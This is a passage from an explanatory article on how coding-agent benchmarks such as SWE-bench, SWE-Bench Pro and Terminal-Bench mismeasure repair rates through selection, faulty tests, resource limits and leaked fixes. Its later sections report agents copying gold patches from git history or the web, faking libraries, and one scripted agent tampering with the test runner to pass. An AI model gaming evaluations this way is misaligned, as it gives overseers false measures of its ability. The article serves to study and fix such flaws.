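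This interval is wide because it is calculated without any assumptions about the dropped reports. Its width is 1 − *r*, the share of reports dropped, so neither more runs nor a better agent would narrow it. If an agent repaired 80% of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, its rate over the 11,407 candidates could be from 16% to 96%. The interval also covers only the reports that the benchmark's makers collected. AgentIssue-Bench's 201 issues, for example, already had clear descriptions and known fixes, which many bug reports lack.

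The upper limit is hard to believe because the agent would have to repair every bug the researchers dropped while failing on most of the bugs they kept. If the dropped reports are at least as hard as the kept ones, *d* is no greater than *q*, and the interval for AgentIssue-Bench narrows to 3–13%.

That assumption is reasonable for bugs that appear in only some runs, because an agent would also struggle to check its fix. It is weaker for a bug that can no longer be reproduced because a library has disappeared. The fix might be a single line, and a developer using an agent when the bug was reported would still have had the library.

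Measuring *d* on a random sample would be better. Suppose researchers picked 30 of the 151 dropped issues at random, rebuilt all 30 however much work it took, and found that the agent repaired three. A 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from about 2% to 27%. The overall rate would then be between about 5% and 23% (ignoring the uncertainty in *q*), a range less than half as wide as the original interval.

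Some of the 30 issues would probably still be impossible to reproduce. For those, people could compare the agent's patch with the developers' fix, which exists for all 201 issues. Judging a patch without running it is less reliable, but better than not judging it at all. Benchmark makers could also publish why each issue was dropped, so that readers can make different assumptions about missing libraries and bugs that appear only intermittently.

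### Benchmark reports and real requests

Selection also affects how tasks are worded. People who file issues are writing for strangers, so they tend to explain themselves, and benchmark makers then remove some of the vague reports. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 opening requests that developers typed to coding agents. Descriptions that just stated the problem, or added a little context such as a link, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks.

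Grosse's report about usernames is a good example of the benchmark style because it includes a ready-made pattern. A developer talking to an agent might just type "usernames can end in a newline, fix it".

To measure how this difference affects the score, Kim and colleagues selected 381 tasks with unusually complete descriptions. They used GPT-5.4 to split each description by type of information and rewrite it in a casual style, then chose which parts to show the agent. They left the code, tests and gold patch unchanged. Seven models attempted both the original and the realistic versions with mini-SWE-agent, three times each.

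With realistic requests, the repair rates of all seven fell by between 4.0 and 8.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.4. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

In a further experiment with four of the models, removing links and similar extras, environment details and reproduction steps from the bug reports lowered the repair rate by only 1.8 points in total, and none of these removals caused a statistically significant drop. Removing the description of the expected behavior lowered it by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for every model. The casual style made no difference to bug fixes on average.

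Environment details may help so little because the agent already has a container with suitable versions of everything. They could matter more on a developer's own computer, or for a bug that occurs only on Windows. An agent can often work out the reproduction steps from the problem and write its own script.

The realistic wording also changed the ranking. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, but its lead was only half a point, less than the usual variation between runs. Kim and colleagues write that the gap between the two models shifted by 3.7 points, but the shift calculated from the scores in their own table is 1.5. They did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

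The 6.4 points may overstate how much worse agents serve real users. A real user can answer an agent's question or correct its first attempt, but the experiment allowed neither. The tests also require the behaviour the original developers chose, even when the shortened request no longer mentions it, so an agent that has to guess may fail even if its choice is sensible.

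## When the tests reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones

Even an agent that receives the whole issue may have to guess what the tests require. Developers add a test to a pull request to confirm that their own fix works and to catch later changes that break it. They know what they named the new function and how they worded its error message, so their test can safely check for those details. When a benchmark uses the same test to judge agents, it may reject a correct fix that differs from the developers' version, or accept a wrong one because the test checks too little.

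The issue doesn't always specify every detail of the fix. OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors often work out the details in long discussions, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests may not match.

### Four kinds of faulty task

OpenAI sorts faulty tasks into four kinds. Some have overly strict tests, which demand one particular way of writing the fix. The pyreverse task pylint-4551 is one of them, because its tests import a new function, `get_annotation`, that the report never names:

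```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If an agent gives its function a different name from the one the test file imports, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. Every required test in that file then counts as failed, including old ones unrelated to the bug.

A strict test can also require a particular value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes the task django-16667, in which a form for choosing dates crashes if someone submits a very large year. The tests pass only if the form returns the text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the form already does for other invalid dates. That would stop the crash, but the agent would fail the task.

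Other tasks have underspecified prompts, which leave out something the tests check. The pull request behind sympy-18199 resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations about remainders. The task description covers only one of them, a missing solution of zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed this problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Low-coverage tests leave part of the requested change unchecked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program called flipt, where the agent has to add a cache to store recent results. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never saves or finds anything would pass.

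Finally, a misleading prompt tells the agent to do something that the tests reject. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the description says that a line in a table of contents should begin with one space and gives examples. The tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The distinction between strict tests and underspecified prompts is unclear. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the pylint issue would make its tests fair without changing them.

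### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests were too strict in 49 tasks and checked for something the description left out in 26. The other seven had various problems.

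The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 often failed them. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of Verified would be faulty, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) treats this figure as a minimum. The audit was also a poor way to find low-coverage tests. These tests accept almost any fix, so o3 would usually have passed them and OpenAI would not have reviewed those tasks.

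The audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July, started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to mark 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those tasks. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

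Nobody reviewed the remaining 445 tasks in detail, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed. On the other hand, the engineers saw only tasks the filter had marked as suspicious, which may have made them quicker to find fault. However, they had to form their own opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before reading the automated analysis.

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. To spot low coverage, a reviewer has to think of something the tests don't check, which is probably harder than noticing that they require an unexplained name.

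### How an agent can pass a broken task

By the time of the second audit, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the agent with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

This is possible because agents can often pass a "broken" task. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, and a strict test accepts a fix that happens to make the same choice as the developers, which agents' fixes often do. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, such as an exact error message or the order of a list, yet nearly all the leading agents passed them. The agents may have copied a convention from the surrounding code or seen the developers' fix during training.

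Leaving out the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower the score. If the agent passed only 105 of the 249 broken tasks, it solved all 482 sound ones. If it passed all 249, it solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. The published score doesn't show where between 70% and 100% the agent's score on the sound tasks falls.

### How test errors affect scores and rankings

The effect of both errors on a repair rate follows from a short formula. Let *t* be the share of tasks that an agent really fixes, *a* the chance that a correct fix passes the tests, and *b* the chance that a wrong fix passes. Then:

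```
observed rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b
```

With perfect tests, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the observed rate equals *t*. Suppose instead that an agent fixes 70% of the tasks, and that 90% of correct fixes and 20% of wrong ones pass. The observed rate is then 63% + 6% = 69%. The tests rejected correct fixes on 7% of the tasks and accepted wrong ones on 6%, so the observed rate is close to the true rate only because these errors nearly cancel.

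If *a* and *b* are the same for every agent, and correct fixes pass more often than wrong ones, the ranking stays the same. But the differences between agents shrink, because each is multiplied by *a* − *b*. In the example, *a* − *b* is 0.7, so a true lead of ten points is measured as seven.

The ranking can change if the tests treat two agents differently:

| Agent | Really fixes | Correct fixes that pass | Wrong fixes that pass | Observed rate |
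|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 10% | 62.5% |
| B | 65% | 95% | 20% | 68.8% |

Agent A fixes more bugs, but agent B scores six points higher. B may have memorized the developers' code and so use the names that the tests require. It may also tend to fix only the example in the bug report, which is often the only case the tests check.

### How often correct fixes fail

A wrong patch that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails is little evidence that a test is too strict until somebody decides whether the patch was correct. Aggarwal and Hu used language models to make this decision for whole benchmarks.

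Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and tests of each task, without the project's code or the gold patch. They asked the models to imagine competent developers each writing a correct fix, and to judge whether all of those fixes would pass. They flagged a task only if both models expected some reasonable fix to fail. Of 206 tasks whose tests had been classed as too strict or fine, based on earlier human reviews and agents' results, this method flagged 89% of those with too-strict tests and 4% of the rest.

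It then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap could arise because flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches for the flagged tasks. All of these patches had passed the pass-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened any test requirement that the description left open, usually by changing about 11 lines. Each loosened set of tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the gold patch. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

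Weakening a test lets some wrong patches pass. So Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks also passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches the researchers read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The same probably happened with some of the 61%.

The model left all 79 tasks alone when given the choice. This evidence is weaker because the same model was one of the two judges, so its choices were partly being compared with its own judgments.

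If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound.

The number of flagged tasks also depends on what auditors expect an agent to infer. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flag a task if at least one reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests require. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing benchmarks, is more lenient. It treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most models meet it without being told. Some of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flag would be acceptable under that rule. But models can meet a requirement because they remember the original fix, so some unfair tests may be acceptable under the rule too.

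An older count for SWE-bench Lite is lower. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the makers of the Agentless scaffold inspected all 300 tasks and found that 10% lacked necessary information, such as a name or exact wording.

### How often wrong fixes pass

Researchers find weak tests by writing more tests and checking which accepted patches fail them. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write the additional tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. It also found errors in how the original SWE-bench harness parsed test output, which made some verdicts wrong regardless of what the tests checked.

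Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weaknesses in the tests more aggressively. They first had a language model write tests for lines of code connected to the gold patch that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write patches that were wrong but still passed all the tests. Three models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the gold patch. If it did, a model wrote another test to reject it. The procedure also loosened new tests that rejected equivalent fixes.

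This produced stronger tests for about half of Verified. Yu and colleagues ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The runner-up's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and it took the lead. The new tests therefore rejected more of the previously accepted patches for some agents than for others, as in the example of agents A and B.

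Not every rejected patch is clearly wrong. In django-10973, Django's developers changed how the program passes a password to the PostgreSQL database system. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and 25 previously accepted patches failed. Those patches would crash on such a password. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and most people would enter one as text, so the new test could itself count as too strict.

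Comparing behaviour with the gold patch has the same difficulty. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of accepted patches failed other tests that the developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the gold patch. The first figure is good evidence of wrong fixes. The second includes patches that differ harmlessly, so it is better read as an upper limit on how many could be wrong.

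Combining the results of Yu and colleagues with those of Aggarwal and Hu gives a rough estimate of the numbers in the formula. The average agent in the first study passed 73.6% of the tasks, including 14.6% with patches that the new tests rejected. In the second study, loosened tests added about 9% for a typical agent. If we take both figures at face value, the agent correctly fixed 73.6 − 14.6 + 9 = 68% of the tasks. The original tests would then have accepted about 87% of its correct fixes and about 46% of its wrong ones.

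On these numbers, a true lead of ten points would appear as only four. The two studies used leaderboards from different dates, and each probably overstates the error it measured, so the real shrinkage is likely smaller. Still, the estimate suggests that an average score can be off by only a few points even when the tests misjudge many individual patches.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on how quickly another program responds. In the formula, it lowers *a*, the chance that a correct fix passes. Repeated checks, such as AgentIssue-Bench's three runs, catch only fairly unreliable tests. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five checks in a row. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

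Rare failures also add up when a task has many tests. If each of the 51 pass-to-pass tests in the median SWE-bench task failed independently once in a thousand runs, a correct fix would fail about 5% of the time.

Tests that randomly reject correct fixes usually have little effect on the average score. If one in ten tasks had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct fix, an agent that fixed everything would lose half a percentage point on average. However, it would lose different tasks on each run, which adds to the random variation between agents with similar scores.

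Rerunning the tests can help, but only if the tester treats passes and failures alike. A fail-to-pass test for an intermittent bug may pass by luck on code that still has the bug. If a wrong fix has a 5% chance of passing each run, and the tester reruns only failures and accepts any pass within five attempts, the chance of accepting the fix rises to 23%.

Dan and colleagues also found that in 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file instead of particular tests, so any unrelated or flaky failure in that file would reject a correct fix. The software that ran some of the Python tests started up to 128 parallel processes for small test files and crashed without running anything. The researchers removed the 16 tasks and limited the number of processes to four.

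### Accepted patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers look at more than test results before they merge a patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks in Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept each patch or request changes, and they did not know who or what had written it.

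They also reviewed 47 of the original gold patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' opinions vary. It divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for variation in their decisions.

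The maintainers rejected some patches because they left the bug in place or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for style or conventions can still be correct in the sense used in the error formula, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches the tests accepted were wrong. METR also notes that a human contributor would normally get feedback and a chance to revise, while each agent had only one attempt. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

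The 31 patches that had failed the tests give some evidence of how often tests reject correct fixes. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one. Aggarwal and Hu's 61% is much higher, but it applies only to tasks already flagged as too strict. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

Another reason may be that the agents improved. Older agents fail many tasks because their fixes are wrong. Newer agents solve most of those tasks, so a larger share of their remaining failures comes from tasks with unfair tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved were flagged, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

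### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues, who describe it, changed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and kept 642. They count each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
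| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. But for 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer unnecessary tests. The first three rows are closest to OpenAI's categories and add up to 190 tasks, or 26%, so the two teams broadly agree about how common these faults were.

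Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests to fit the descriptions, whereas Dan and colleagues changed the descriptions. If the tests required something reasonable that the description left out, they added it to the description. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. For edits that came out of the audits, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a fix from the new description. The team kept the edit only if that fix passed.

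In one repaired task, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When agents couldn't read an application's name, they used the folder name and reported `Sample.app`, but the tests required `Sample`. None of the agents in the first audit solved this task. After the task description said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

Some scores rose under a new test harness even though the agents' patches had not changed. The old harness could not add its hidden tests when an agent had edited a data file that those tests also had to change, which caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The new harness restores the file before adding the tests.

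Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. At least one system solved each task, so none is impossible. However, Dan and colleagues had used failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for faulty tasks. Failures by other models could not lead them to repair or remove a task, so the audit probably favoured these two slightly. It affected few tasks, since this part of the audit flagged only 54, 39 of which the other audit had missed.

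### Hints that give away the solution

Adding details to a description makes the tests fairer but can also leave the agent less to work out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studied how much an agent needs to know. It found that 66 of 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro had at least one name that the gold patch introduces and the tests use, or the reverse. The sample included only tasks in which two existing methods had found new names, so this is not a rate for the whole benchmark.

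One of these tasks asks the agent to add a function to Ansible, a program for managing computers. A short hint states the function's name, its file and its inputs:

```
get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)
```

A complete hint also includes the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise. It is 13 times as long and contains much of the solution.

GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the 131 tasks when given short hints covering only the names shared between code and tests. When the same kind of hints covered many more names, up to an average of 17 per task, it solved between 92 and 95. The researchers ran each version only once, so a difference of one to four tasks could be due to chance. A benchmark maker can probably remove much of the guesswork by giving only the names that the tests need.

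Hints still change what the benchmark measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* distinguishes solving an original issue from solving an edited description, and recommends reporting where added requirements came from and when they were added. A score on the revised SWE-Bench Pro measures success at solving edited descriptions.

### Tasks written for evaluation

OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks for testing models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is one attempt. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for correctness and design. A patch that misses one of the most important criteria, called blocking criteria, scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6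 Astra at 42.8%. These scores aren't repair rates, so they can't be compared directly with SWE-bench results.

The developers did not assume that the merged fix was right, and their reference solution differs from it in 80% of the tasks. Reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged fixes. These findings and the 68% acceptance rate for gold patches in METR's study are reasons to treat a gold patch as one good attempt rather than the definition of a correct fix.

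Cognition claims in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark's first version made 81% fewer wrong judgements than other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from the company's own analysis of agents' attempts, and Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the comparison.

Rubrics can catch errors that tests miss, but they can also be too strict. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from the task django-14122, which concerns how Django groups the results of a database query. One patch broke queries that specified an order, and the benchmark's tests did not catch the error. The rubric did, and it gave the patch 0.083 out of 1, compared with 0.958 for the gold patch. But most of that difference came from other criteria. Some required the gold patch's method, and others marked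 the patch down for losing behaviour that it had in fact kept.

FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately includes requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Many maintainers would expect this of a human colleague. Others might prefer a patch that changes only what they asked for, but an agent that submitted one would lose points.

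## What the agent has during the run: computing resources, network access and known fixes

Tests and rubrics evaluate only the patch an agent submits. Before submitting it, the agent may spend an hour in the container reading code, installing packages and running its own tests. Whoever sets up the run decides how much memory and time the agent gets, whether it can reach the internet, and whether the container still holds the project's later history. These choices can change the repair rate even when the agent, the tasks and the tests stay the same.

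### Memory and processor limits

Testers usually run many containers on one machine and limit the resources each can use. The software that runs the containers has one setting for how much memory to reserve for each container and another for the limit above which it kills the container. If both are set to the same value, even a brief spike in memory use can end the run.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0. This benchmark, described by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues in *Terminal-Bench*, gives agents difficult command-line tasks, such as compiling a compiler or moving a statistical model from R to Python. It doesn't use bug reports, but the agents work in containers, as they do in SWE-bench, so similar limits apply.

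In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Segato reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Anthropic had used the benchmark's recommended amount for each task as both the reserve and the ceiling, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily. Anthropic then tried six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

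| Resources per task | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strict limit | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing computing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

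Above the threefold ceiling, more memory let agents solve tasks in new ways. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about two points of the gain would remain unexplained. Segato attributes the gain to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

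In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before they start on the problem. An agent that writes the mathematics itself, using only Python's standard library, can still succeed. The memory limit can therefore change which of two agents scores higher.

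The effect on SWE-bench was much smaller. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory, equivalent to three or four problems. The standard error of that difference could be as high as 1.5 points, but would be lower if most problems had the same result on every attempt. Anthropic found effects in the same direction with several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

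Memory can also run out during grading. The old SWE-Bench Pro harness ran each project's entire test suite for Go-language tasks, and some of these runs crashed or took too long. Dan and colleagues eliminated these failures by running only the relevant packages' tests on 253 tasks.

Segato recommends that testers publish both the computing resources reserved for the agent and the maximum it can use, and that readers distrust leads of under three points unless the setups match. Three points is a cautious threshold for SWE-bench if only memory differs, since a fivefold increase in memory raised scores by about 1.5 points.

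### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those runs passed anyway. If the other 13 had also passed with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%.

How late runs are scored matters more here than the time limit itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the limit, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Under that rule, Gemini's 65 late passes would have been failures and its score would have been about 85%.

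Under a time limit, such as 50 minutes, an agent also gets fewer steps when the provider's servers are busy and respond slowly. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but Anthropic has not measured the effect formally.

Terminal-Bench changed its resource limits in version 4.0, released in August 2026 according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Snorkel AI, which contributes to the benchmark, says agents had failed some version 3.0 tasks because the limits were too low, not because the agents lacked the ability. Following Anthropic's method, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. These limits are more generous than a threefold ceiling on version 2.0, where removing the ceiling still raised the success rate.

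Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The limit no longer rewards speed, so an agent can score well even if its run is very expensive. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time.

Terminal-Bench's new version numbers show what testers have to redo after a change. If the first number changes, as it does when memory or time limits change, testers have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they have to grade the saved work again, and if only the third changes, old scores still count. Pinning a dependency changes the third number, but old scores remain valid only if the pin keeps the version that earlier agents had.

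### Fixes that the agent can look up

Terminal-Bench 4.0 also dropped two tasks because their solutions were public. SWE-bench could not apply that rule because the fix for every task is in the project's public history.

The container may even include the fix. Git, the program that records a project's commits, stores them next to the current files. Resetting those files to the base commit does not necessarily delete the later commits, including the one with the gold patch. Users reported this problem on the GitHub pages of SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro in 2025.

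SWE-bench has since removed the later commits from its images, but copies downloaded before the change still contain them. The Center for AI Safety warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the ready-made images in one public registry may still have this problem.

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tried to measure how much these leaks affect scores. It competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and it also tested its own model, Composer 2.5. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor used a language model to review the logs of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest effort setting), without giving it the pass or fail results. The language model classified the fix as found on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's stored history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had used a retrieved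 fix.

Cursor then repeated the evaluation without the later history and with internet access only for package downloads. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, usual → strict | Drop | SWE-Bench Pro, usual → strict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% → 82.03% | 9.1 points | 87.1% → 73.0% | 14.1 points |
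| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% → 71.60% | 7.5 points | 74.7% → 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% → 76.06% | 0.3 points | | Under 1 point |

A copied fix raises the score only if the agent would otherwise have failed. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, and retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of that score, or about 55 points. Closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could probably have repaired about three quarters of those bugs without the retrieved fixes.

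Dan and colleagues had a similar result with an unnamed leading model. It had copied the developers' fix on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of these (68%) after they blocked GitHub. The other 114 tasks account for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark.

Datacurve, another company, found more copying by the older Claude models than would be expected from Cursor's scores. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and attributed about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes to fixes copied from the stored history. Copying occurred in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's test, which would require it to repair more than nine in ten of the bugs whose fixes it had copied without that help. That seems high, so differences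 in the prompts, images or choice of runs probably explain part of the gap. Datacurve also makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in the matter.

Jain concludes that newer models exploit leaks far more often than older ones, though the pattern was weaker for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5, for example, lost between 1.1 and 3.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on its effort setting. Models also made more attempts to find the answer when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. When Dan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

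A mismatched image can also prompt an agent to look for the existing fix. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the image, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Blocking access to known fixes changed the rankings. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor lists on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it may benefit from doubts about public ones, but the model that dropped to last place is its own. Superconductor, which helps customers choose a coding agent, ran similar tests. Its top-ranked agent, which used Grok 4.5, fell to eighth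 place once it could no longer find the solutions in the code history.

### Closing the leaks

Removing later commits from the container keeps the agent from finding the fix in the repository's history, but network access is harder to control. The Center for AI Safety blocks GitHub's addresses, but a blocklist can miss other sites that host the fix. Allowing only listed addresses is safer, and Dan and colleagues allow only the connection to the model. They also turn off web tools that some scaffolds run outside the container.

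Cursor also permits package downloads because agents often need them, but a package index may offer a later release of the project being repaired, with the fix already in it. An index limited to releases up to a given date, like the one in *TimeMachine-bench*, would hide that release.

When a closed network kept some agents from downloading a library, they made a fake one or altered stored files outside the project. Their patches passed in the container where they had worked but failed in a fresh one, so Dan and colleagues now transfer only the patch to a clean container for grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded in the agent's own container, where a scripted agent changed no source code but got full marks by tampering with the software that ran the tests. Grading in a clean container won't reveal a fake library included in the patch, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches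 for signs of one.

Strict settings may also prevent an agent from fixing some bugs legitimately, since developers normally read documentation online. This could explain some of the drop in Cursor's scores.

Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access when it runs FrontierCode 2.0. Rules and a language model then check the logs, and any attempt that looked up the developers' solution scores zero. Agents can work as they normally would, but the score can understate how many bugs they can fix, because an agent that looked up a solution might have fixed the bug without it. If Cursor's audit is accurate, giving zero to every retrieved fix would have cut Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 87% to about 32%, whereas blocking access to the fixes cut it to 73%. The 73% is a better estimate of how many bugs the agent can repair.

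Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026, about a month after launching the index. It made the same replacement in its broader Intelligence Index, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The version history of the Coding Agent Index doesn't include a reason. Reports of copied fixes had appeared in late May and may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit of the benchmark's faulty tests until July, after the change. FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October.

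### Fixes that the model remembers

A model may have learned a fix during training, before the run begins. AI companies train models on large amounts of public text and code, which can include a benchmark's issues, gold patches and tests. Researchers call this contamination.

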